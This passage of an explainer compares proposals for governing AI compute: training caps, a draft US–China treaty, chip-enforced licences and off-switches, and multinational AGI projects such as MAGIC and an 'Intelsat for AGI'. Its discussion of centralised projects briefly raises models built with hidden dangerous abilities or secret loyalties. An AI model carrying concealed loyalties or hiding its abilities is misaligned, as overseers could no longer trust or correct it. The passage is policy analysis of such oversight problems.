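Customers also look for substitutes, especially after a supply is interrupted. China stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan for a time in 2010, and over the next decade Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. The US government has paid for new rare-earth refining and taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. If an authority could use stocks or other sellers to make up quickly for half of all refusals, the yearly risk from each supplier would fall from 2% to 1%, and the chance of ten years without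 a serious shortage would be the 61% given above. Some products are much harder to replace than others, and nobody has yet offered chipmakers an alternative to ASML's most advanced machines.

Installed chips keep running if a delivery doesn't arrive, so an authority could continue its training runs through a short interruption and regain some of its lost share of compute when deliveries resumed.

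Counting deliveries also misses what a supplier can gain without stopping them. China suspended its October 2025 controls before most of them took effect, so the calculation would hardly count them as a refusal. But in the deal that suspended those controls, the United States gave up one of its own export rules, at least for a year.

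## Caps on training runs and licences enforced by chips

American export licences leave American developers free to train whatever they like, but two proposals would limit training itself, for everyone. One is in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. The other is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). These writers all want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, because they believe nobody yet knows how to control it.

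Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. About 29,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a tenth of Aguirre's cap and a hundred times the treaty's.

### Aguirre's caps and permits

Aguirre set his training cap above the compute used in any run completed when he wrote. The compute in the largest runs has doubled about every six months (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so the biggest developers may have reached the cap by now. Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system may run to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Without this second cap, a developer could make up for less training by running the finished model with far more compute.

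He counts a model's training compute broadly, including the compute used to prepare its data, to train it later for particular tasks, and to train other models that helped to produce it. If a company spends 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each run is under the cap, but the smaller model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP exceeds it. A regulator applying this rule would need to know where training data came from, and a developer who collects text from the open internet would often struggle to tell which text another company's model generated.

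Below the caps, the permission a developer needs would depend on the system's autonomy (acting for many steps without supervision), generality (handling tasks it wasn't trained for) and intelligence (matching human experts). In the table, a "safety case" is a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
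| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Any, if over either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

National regulators would give these approvals, but a developer would have to know before training whether a system will have all three properties. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate what a system can do, but chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities.

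Developers would report the compute behind every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, at first through quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Chips in clusters of more than about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working.

The penalties Aguirre proposes fall mainly on companies and their managers. A developer whose system was strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even without being at fault, and everyone responsible for the system would share that liability. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could be crimes. Developers could avoid the no-fault rule by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe, or at no more than a tenth of the caps. Aguirre accepts that lawsuits are the wrong tool for very large harms, so he also wants the caps.

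Under his plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop runs above the cap, while warning that it might lift the pause if other countries didn't follow. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

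### The draft treaty

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that much compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data centre. The developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and could use only training methods on an approved list. Anyone could carry out smaller runs without approval.

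An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body. In an emergency, the head could change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

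Inspectors would watch the declared sites with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check whether the operator had described it honestly. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

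Undeclared clusters are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips but possibly very difficult to find one with fewer than 100, and they aren't sure about 1,000. Under their assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach the threshold at which training is banned in about 12 days. Their plan relies partly on informers, to whom member countries would offer asylum, and on inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice.

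Each government would set its own penalties for people who broke the rules. The Council could require a country to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its clusters.

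These powers would be much weaker against the two leading members, the United States and China. The Council can act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own facilities or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues leave in place the kind of veto that Baruch tried to abolish in 1946, and expect each government to rely on its own intelligence services. If one caught the other cheating, it could protest, leave the treaty or attack. It could protest or attack without a treaty too, but the treaty would give it a clearer limit to monitor and more evidence of a violation.

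### How a chip checks its licence

Aguirre's governor would issue licences that chips check for themselves, and the treaty's negotiators could add such licences to their draft. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, the block has an allowance of zero operations.
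2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

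The owner can't reuse a licence, because the block requires a signature on a new random number each time. Each block also does a small but essential job, such as sending data to the right part of the chip, so a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

Petrie designed the chip to stop by default because an "off" command can't reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded room. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a chip can get its licence without an internet connection, because someone can bring the file on a drive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes the option of slowing down an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it.

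The amount of work a licence allows determines how quickly an authority can act. If 29,000 H100s each had one day's work left when the authority stopped renewing their licences, they could still do about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the treaty's limit. With a month's work left, they could do thirty times as much. Very short licences avoid this, but a broken network connection could then shut down a hospital's AI service, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days.

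A licence applies to a single chip, whereas a cap applies to a training run that may use hundreds of thousands of chips. An issuer that renews 290,000 ordinary licences can't tell whether the chips are answering users' questions or working together on a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart suggest renewing a licence only if the chip reports what it has been doing. Aguirre also proposes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. Without an addition like these, an authority can use licences to switch chips off but must find out in another way when to do so.

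### Who would hold the signing keys

Petrie doesn't say who should issue licences, though he mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a national regulator or treaty body in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. In Aguirre's scheme, the governor would by default be the company that sells the chips, according to a note in *How to not build AGI*, the web version of his chapter on the caps.

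A chip company that held the keys for issuing licences could stop a customer's existing clusters within days, whereas Nvidia can now only refuse to supply new chips. A government could hold the keys itself to avoid this, but it would still need Nvidia to design the security blocks and TSMC to make them correctly.

The choice would also be hard to reverse. The block checks signatures with a second, public key, which Petrie would build permanently into the circuit. Whoever holds the matching secret key when the chip is made can therefore license it for the rest of its life. A new government or treaty body would need that secret key to take over licensing, because passing a law wouldn't change the chip. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop permanently.

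Petrie and Aguirre both suggest dividing the power to sign licences among several parties. If a licence needs signatures from any three of five parties, the chips stop only if three refuse, but if it needs all five, any one of them can stop the chips. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a dangerous run secretly but easier to shut down a legitimate one, perhaps during an unrelated trade dispute. Scher and colleagues mention the option of having two countries hold keys and requiring both to sign, which would let each switch off the other's chips.

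The public could also share in the decision. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that people affected by an AI agent pay to support or oppose its operation, and that its chips receive a licence only if support is high enough. They add up the square roots of the payments on each side and square the result, so that many small payments count for more than one large one. Five supporters who pay 4 each get (5 × 2)² = 100 points and defeat one opponent who pays 36 and gets 36 points, even though the supporters pay only 20 in total. But Chandra and colleagues exclude systems that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, the ones that worry Aguirre and the treaty's drafters. Someone else would also have to set the maximum compute that a vote could release.

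### How ready the hardware was in 2026

Aguirre argues that current AI chips already have the features needed for a first version, which he compares to phones that owners can lock after a theft. But Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware in April 2026 and concluded that licences enforced by the chip still needed research and development. He uses that category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The H100 counts its own operations, but engineers added the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

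Scher and Thiergart think software updates might add licences to current chips, but that the licences would be very unlikely to withstand tampering by a government. A state with thousands of chips to unlock has much more money and skill than a phone thief. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim to make tampering visible to inspectors rather than impossible, as the IAEA does with seals and cameras.

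Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure licensing, and that it would take four more years to spread. If the work had started in April 2026, chips with secure licensing would become common sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no controls. If the world's compute kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, chips without locks would make up less than 1% of it four years after locks became compulsory, but there could still be millions of them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many of these chips there are, not on their share of compute, so they would track down existing chips as well as new ones.

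### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A fixed cap on compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years, it would be 3⁵ = 243 times lower, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. After a little over four years, runs below the treaty's lower threshold, which need no permission, would produce models as capable as those from runs banned today.

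The authority could lower the cap by the same factor, but after five years the limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one H100. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or plausibly every five to fourteen months. Aguirre cites a study that found a 2.5-fold fall each year for image recognition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the figure for language models was about fourfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), could account for an improvement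 of less than a hundredfold in small models between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. They found that most of the larger gain appears only when developers use a lot of compute.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed each year | What a fixed cap allows after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At most 1.5-fold | Up to 8 times as much |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 20 times |
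| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 98 times |
| Scher and colleagues' figure | 3-fold | 243 times |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1,024 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 4,096 times |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a low cap might last longer than a high one, though 10²⁴ FLOP is still far more than they used in their experiments. Progress also comes in sudden jumps that averages obscure. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years' progress. All these figures describe the past, but Scher and colleagues expect progress to speed up if AI systems take over much of AI research.

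Aguirre's main answer is that the agency can lower the cap. He accepts that caps will become harder to maintain over the next decade, and that regulators may eventually have to judge systems by their abilities and risks instead. He still thinks the delay would be valuable, which seems reasonable if people use the time to learn how to control more powerful systems.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would slow AI research by restricting work on much better or cheaper ways to train general AI systems, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips and the methods for making them. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research for a specific use, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

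To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred of them are critical. Governments might be able to watch a group that small. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a few of them could develop a new method on computers too small for the treaty to cover. Inspectors would have the best chance of noticing when the researchers tried to use the method on a large scale, because they would need many chips.

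The ban wouldn't have to work perfectly. If it reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, a fixed cap would allow about 2.5 times as much after five years as at the start, instead of 243 times. But it could face very strong political opposition, because governments would be telling scientists what they may study and publish. American courts have never settled whether the 1946 restrictions on nuclear information violate the constitutional right to free speech.

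### Whether a cap concentrates control

A cap that applies to everyone doesn't give any developer a monopoly on the largest training runs, but it can favour companies that trained large models before it took effect. Under the treaty, companies that had already trained models with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep selling them, while a newcomer couldn't use more than 10²⁴. The published weights of some large models would help newcomers a little, but the leading companies would otherwise have legal protection from new competitors until the rules changed or algorithms improved. Aguirre's higher cap leaves more room to catch up, but only for companies that can afford hundreds of thousands of chips.

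Aguirre concedes that within a country his system would look "a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have so much control over its use. He considers this safer than a merger between the government and the leading AI companies. Regulators under his system would need to make many difficult judgements, such as whether a system is "narrow" or whether a safety case is convincing. A government could use its discretion in these judgements to favour a loyal company or delay one that criticises it.

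Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse central data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence that only one to ten people controlled. The comparison depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive. If it is much further away than they fear, the treaty would give governments new powers without preventing much.

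The American and Chinese governments would hold most of those powers. An inspector from either country could refuse any run between the two thresholds, including one in India or France. The technical body could also allow runs above the banned threshold for purposes its head considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless either government objected. Foreign inspectors might make fewer visits to data centres that a government considered sensitive, which could include the military sites other countries would most want to see.

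Other countries could suggest changes to the treaty but couldn't vote on them, because an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees. The United States and China could therefore raise the cap for everyone. They could also keep the cap but agree to exempt their own projects, and the draft doesn't require them to offer other countries the same exemptions.

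## One multinational body with the sole right to train advanced AI

The draft treaty would put every developer under the same cap. Other proposals would let only one organisation keep training larger models, on behalf of its member states. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most complete such monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.

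### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a model after training is too late, because dangerous abilities may appear during training. MAGIC would therefore be the only institution allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the draft treaty. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 had already taken about 20 times that much. MAGIC's researchers would start with models of roughly GPT-4's size, which would be illegal to train anywhere else.

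The body's researchers would first look for designs that match the abilities of existing models and that they can prove safe. They would build something more capable only if they succeeded. The plan needs a monopoly because safe designs will probably be weaker than unsafe ones for a while, and customers would buy the stronger product if anyone else could sell it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for any design of this kind.

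Member countries would order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, this would need no new monitoring within a country, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That seems optimistic, because a cloud company may not know whether a customer's chips are all training one model. Google and Meta, which train on their own chips, would be enforcing the limit on themselves. Later, members would keep a register of AI chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

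Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead the first coalition. Every member would enforce the ban, but MAGIC would choose which scientists could work on its most sensitive research. The first benefits would be medical and scientific discoveries from systems built for a single task, which MAGIC could share with all members at almost no cost. If it later built safe general systems, members would also share the profits.

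MAGIC would work at one closed site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for revealing secrets and be unable to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. The project kept the bomb secret from the public but not from Soviet spies, and MAGIC would most need to guard against theft by foreign governments.

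Some of MAGIC's safety research would also be dangerous to publish. A way to get the same abilities from a smaller model might make that model easier to control, but someone could use the same method to make the largest existing models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member states.

They leave open whether governments would agree to any of this and what laws a ban would need. They also give no voting rule, no formula for dividing costs or profits, and no plan in case the host country seizes the site. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But chemical companies had a substitute to sell, whereas AI companies would have to stop before MAGIC had found a substitute. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan alongside a global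 cap on compute, argues that MAGIC would bring powerful AI under democratic oversight, but that claim is hard to judge without knowing who would vote.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. He proposes four institutions for the United States and its allies instead:

- Domestic regulators would let a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if it accepted risk assessments, data-centre audits and tests before release.
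- An International AI Agency would set common safety rules and check that countries applied them, at first by reading companies' documents and later by inspecting data centres.
- Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules.
- A public–private partnership would build clusters and carry out the largest training runs.

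The partnership would become a monopoly gradually, without a ban on private training. The partners would first buy one cluster together and train a model on it. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. The partnership would pass its older chips on to licensed companies, which could train smaller models or adapt the partnership's own. This would be a looser monopoly than MAGIC's, since a company with enough older chips might still be able to do a very large training run.

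The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Belfield wants companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to take part, along with TSMC and ASML. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies pay for different levels of access. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

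Allies would help pay but probably wouldn't vote. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each could lead to deadlock or to the US being outvoted. He expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide. Partners who disliked a decision could object or leave.

Cost is one of his main reasons for including allies. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, possible by about 2030, would need an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, at least as many as the world had at the end of 2025.

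### A partnership without a monopoly

Many countries can't afford to train leading models alone, and worry that a foreign government could restrict their access to American or Chinese ones. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that these countries, which they call "AI bridge powers", pool their computers, researchers and data. The partnership would not claim the right to stop anyone else from training.

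The European Union plans five large computing sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If these chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their peak speed, one site could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under ten months. All five could do it together in about two months if they lost no time coordinating, which is difficult across long distances. OpenAI alone was using more than three times as much compute as the five sites combined at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect to match American spending soon, and hope to make up part of the difference with better methods.

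They also hope to bring researchers home. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago to work for American companies, so it is better evidence of where talent comes from than of how many people would move.

The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states, and could also use computers elsewhere. It would try to avoid clusters in non-member countries or under foreign ownership. Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founders, but recommend that member states supervise an appointed management that can act quickly. They don't choose a company to run the clusters. Private firms would mainly adapt the shared models and build products with them.

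### Intelsat's votes and what became of them

The United States has shared control of an important technology, communications satellites, with its allies before. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the arrangement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own a worldwide satellite system. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

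Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If countries still disagreed on certain matters after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever.

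In return for this early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management of the system by 1979. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Then domestic and regional satellites began to compete with it, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

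The philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an unfinished proposal that he expects to be wrong in many details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their role in the chip supply chain. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Members would need its permission to train a model outside the organisation using more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

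The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the nine founders could just reach with their combined 67%.

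The United States could make major decisions alone too if companies, which could own shares but not vote, bought the whole 23% and the count left out their shares. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the voting rule in his draft treaty omits that requirement.

| Proposal | Who would own the clusters | Who would vote | Who would run them |
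|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Presumably MAGIC | Undecided | MAGIC's own staff |
| Allied partnership | The partners jointly, in the US | Probably nobody; the US would decide | Existing companies, as partners |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mainly member states | For the founders to settle | Undecided |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The organisation, with half the compute in the US | Countries, in proportion to shares | One or more AI companies under contract |

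### One project or several

Companies that compete to build the most capable model have a reason to neglect safety, and a single project would have no domestic rival pushing it to hurry. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks. Regulation could slow down competing companies too, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition can also help safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

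It isn't clear how merging the Western projects would affect a race with China. Pooling their compute could increase the American lead, which would give the merged project time to slow down when its models became dangerous. The five largest American developers together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. At the rate world capacity has been growing, OpenAI would gain roughly a year by absorbing the other four, and less if it had to keep serving their customers. But China might merge its own projects in response. The US government would also find it harder to justify a pause if it had created the project to beat China.

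A single project could give spies fewer systems to attack and would probably get more help from the government with security. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a big enough project might have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. The government could provide strong security to every leading company without centralizing training.

The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it, so without them a project could more easily hide dangerous abilities or build secret loyalties into its models. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, since no competitor would be selling anything similar. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a government can reverse this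 policy, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought's paper tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good.

This danger seems greatest when one government controls the whole project, the case that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

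MacAskill is more favourable to a single project, provided several democracies govern it. He thinks each government would insist on checks because it feared the others, and that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. Belfield also rates an allied project above a purely American or corporate one on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he treats corporate projects as one option, so the rankings don't settle whether several well-regulated companies would be better than one project.

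Partner governments could replace rival companies as watchdogs only if they understood the work. A government with a vote but no engineers inside the project would have little chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model. Each member would need its own experts with full access to the code and training data, but strict secrecy rules like MAGIC's would keep most people from seeing the whole project. Giving outsiders more access would also increase the number of people who could leak information.

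A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that leaks might rule out a multilateral project altogether, because it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, which did little harm because a country still had to build and launch its own satellites. In an AI project, the same right would give away much of what the project is supposed to guard. MacAskill proposes encrypting the finished models and giving each founder only a part, so that the models could be used only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. That protects the models, but an engineer could still memorize a training method and take it home.

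### What members could withhold

MAGIC's members would depend heavily on its host. Singapore could cut off the power or take the machines, though a small country would have good reason not to provoke both the United States and China. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have reduced this risk by spreading plants among many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but warn that it would make security and control harder.

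MAGIC's staff would depend on it too, because advanced AI work would be illegal everywhere else and a researcher who resigned would have to change fields. This would weaken the staff's bargaining position at first. After some years, however, few people outside MAGIC would have recent experience training large models, so it would struggle to replace its researchers if many left together.

In Belfield's partnership, the United States would be the host and main decision-maker, so its allies' influence would come from what they supply. The Netherlands and the East Asian allies could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, Britain and Canada could withdraw researchers, and all of them could start a rival project. Belfield calls this second-best for them, partly because the East Asian allies need American protection from China. Like other suppliers, the allies could delay the next cluster but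 couldn't stop a training run on an existing one.

MacAskill's design would give the allies more control over clusters that are already running. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. He includes these switches in case the United States tries to take over the project after the project has built AGI. He doesn't say whether one founder could use them alone. If it could, New Zealand could halt a project worth trillions of dollars during an unrelated quarrel. But a rule that required American consent would let the United States block a shutdown during its own takeover.

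Taiwan has the most to withhold because of TSMC, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still become an ordinary member. The project would therefore depend most on a supplier with little say in its decisions. MacAskill also suggests that if the United States tried to build AGI alone, the chipmaking allies could threaten to stop supplying it, or to supply China instead. He admits such threats seem unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

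Intelsat is an imperfect precedent because the United States had reasons to share control that might not apply to AI. It needed allies for radio frequencies and ground stations, though it could build the satellites itself. It also expected its technical lead to shrink, so it gave up little by promising to share more control later. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AI if it expected its lead to grow. MacAskill's treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then the largest member might no longer need the others.

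The bridge powers' partnership would avoid relying on American models, but Abecassis and colleagues say in a note that their plans assume continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. The US government could therefore stop the partnership's growth by refusing export licences. The partners would have leverage if the Netherlands joined, since American chip companies indirectly depend on ASML's machines. Building their own chip industry would reduce the partners' dependence on American hardware, but would be slow and expensive.

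### What excluded countries might do

Belfield recognises that keeping chips from some countries encourages them to smuggle chips, develop their own or find ways to train with less compute. In 2024 he thought that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years or decades from making comparable chips without foreign suppliers. His estimate of smuggling now looks too low. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks if they were all in one place.

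Even a project that kept all the chips out of China's hands might provoke China. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan as one way China could slow a Western project, and expects China to try harder to steal the resulting models. Belfield hopes that a joint project would frighten China less than a secret American one, because allies would have to know about large training runs and could share some of that information. China may find this less reassuring if the allies can't vote on what the United States does with the models.

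Hausenloy and colleagues would rather include China from the start. This would remove its strongest reason to compete but give it a place in the organisation that guards the secrets. MacAskill would offer countries that stay out a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Half of the 10% of the project set aside for well-behaved countries would be divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive a little under 1% of the project. It could buy more, but the United States would still have 52%.

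## AI 2040 and joint US–Chinese control of chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that many companies go on competing while the United States and China jointly control all their chips. A single international project would instead have one organisation train the most advanced models. *AI 2040* presents the group's recommendation, which its six authors call Plan A, as a year-by-year story.

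In AI 2040, the US and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have taken over AI research completely, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. AI 2040 recommends the deal and doesn't claim that governments will make it. But it does predict the deal's effects, so it is fair to ask whether they would follow.

Much of the detail is in technical supplements, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarises in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander wrote a little of the scenario's text and supports the plan, though he has doubts about parts of it.

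### Registering new chips and finding old ones

The rules would follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) lists them:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers such as Google do the same, and need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres also register, and must show inspectors that they are secure against hackers.
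- Anyone training a model publishes basic facts, such as the size of the training run, and must be able to prove which code is running.
- Chips eventually carry software that lets either the American or the Chinese government stop them at any time.

This last rule is a form of licensing in which chips check their own licences. Until the technology is ready, data centres could have cruder off-switches.

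Each country would send auditors to the other's chip factories and data centres. Alexander expects this to be fairly easy for new chips, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, and inspectors could trace many of the others through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

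The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A government that hid 1.5% of them would have 42,000, enough to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten weeks. If China's stock grew 3.3-fold a year for three years before the deal, the hidden chips would number about 1.5 million, more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

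The 98.5% estimate may also be optimistic. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, twice the 1.5% that AI 2040 expects inspectors to miss. The deal would give American inspectors a right to search Chinese data centres that they did not have then, but they would still depend on the cooperation of a government that might be hiding the chips itself.

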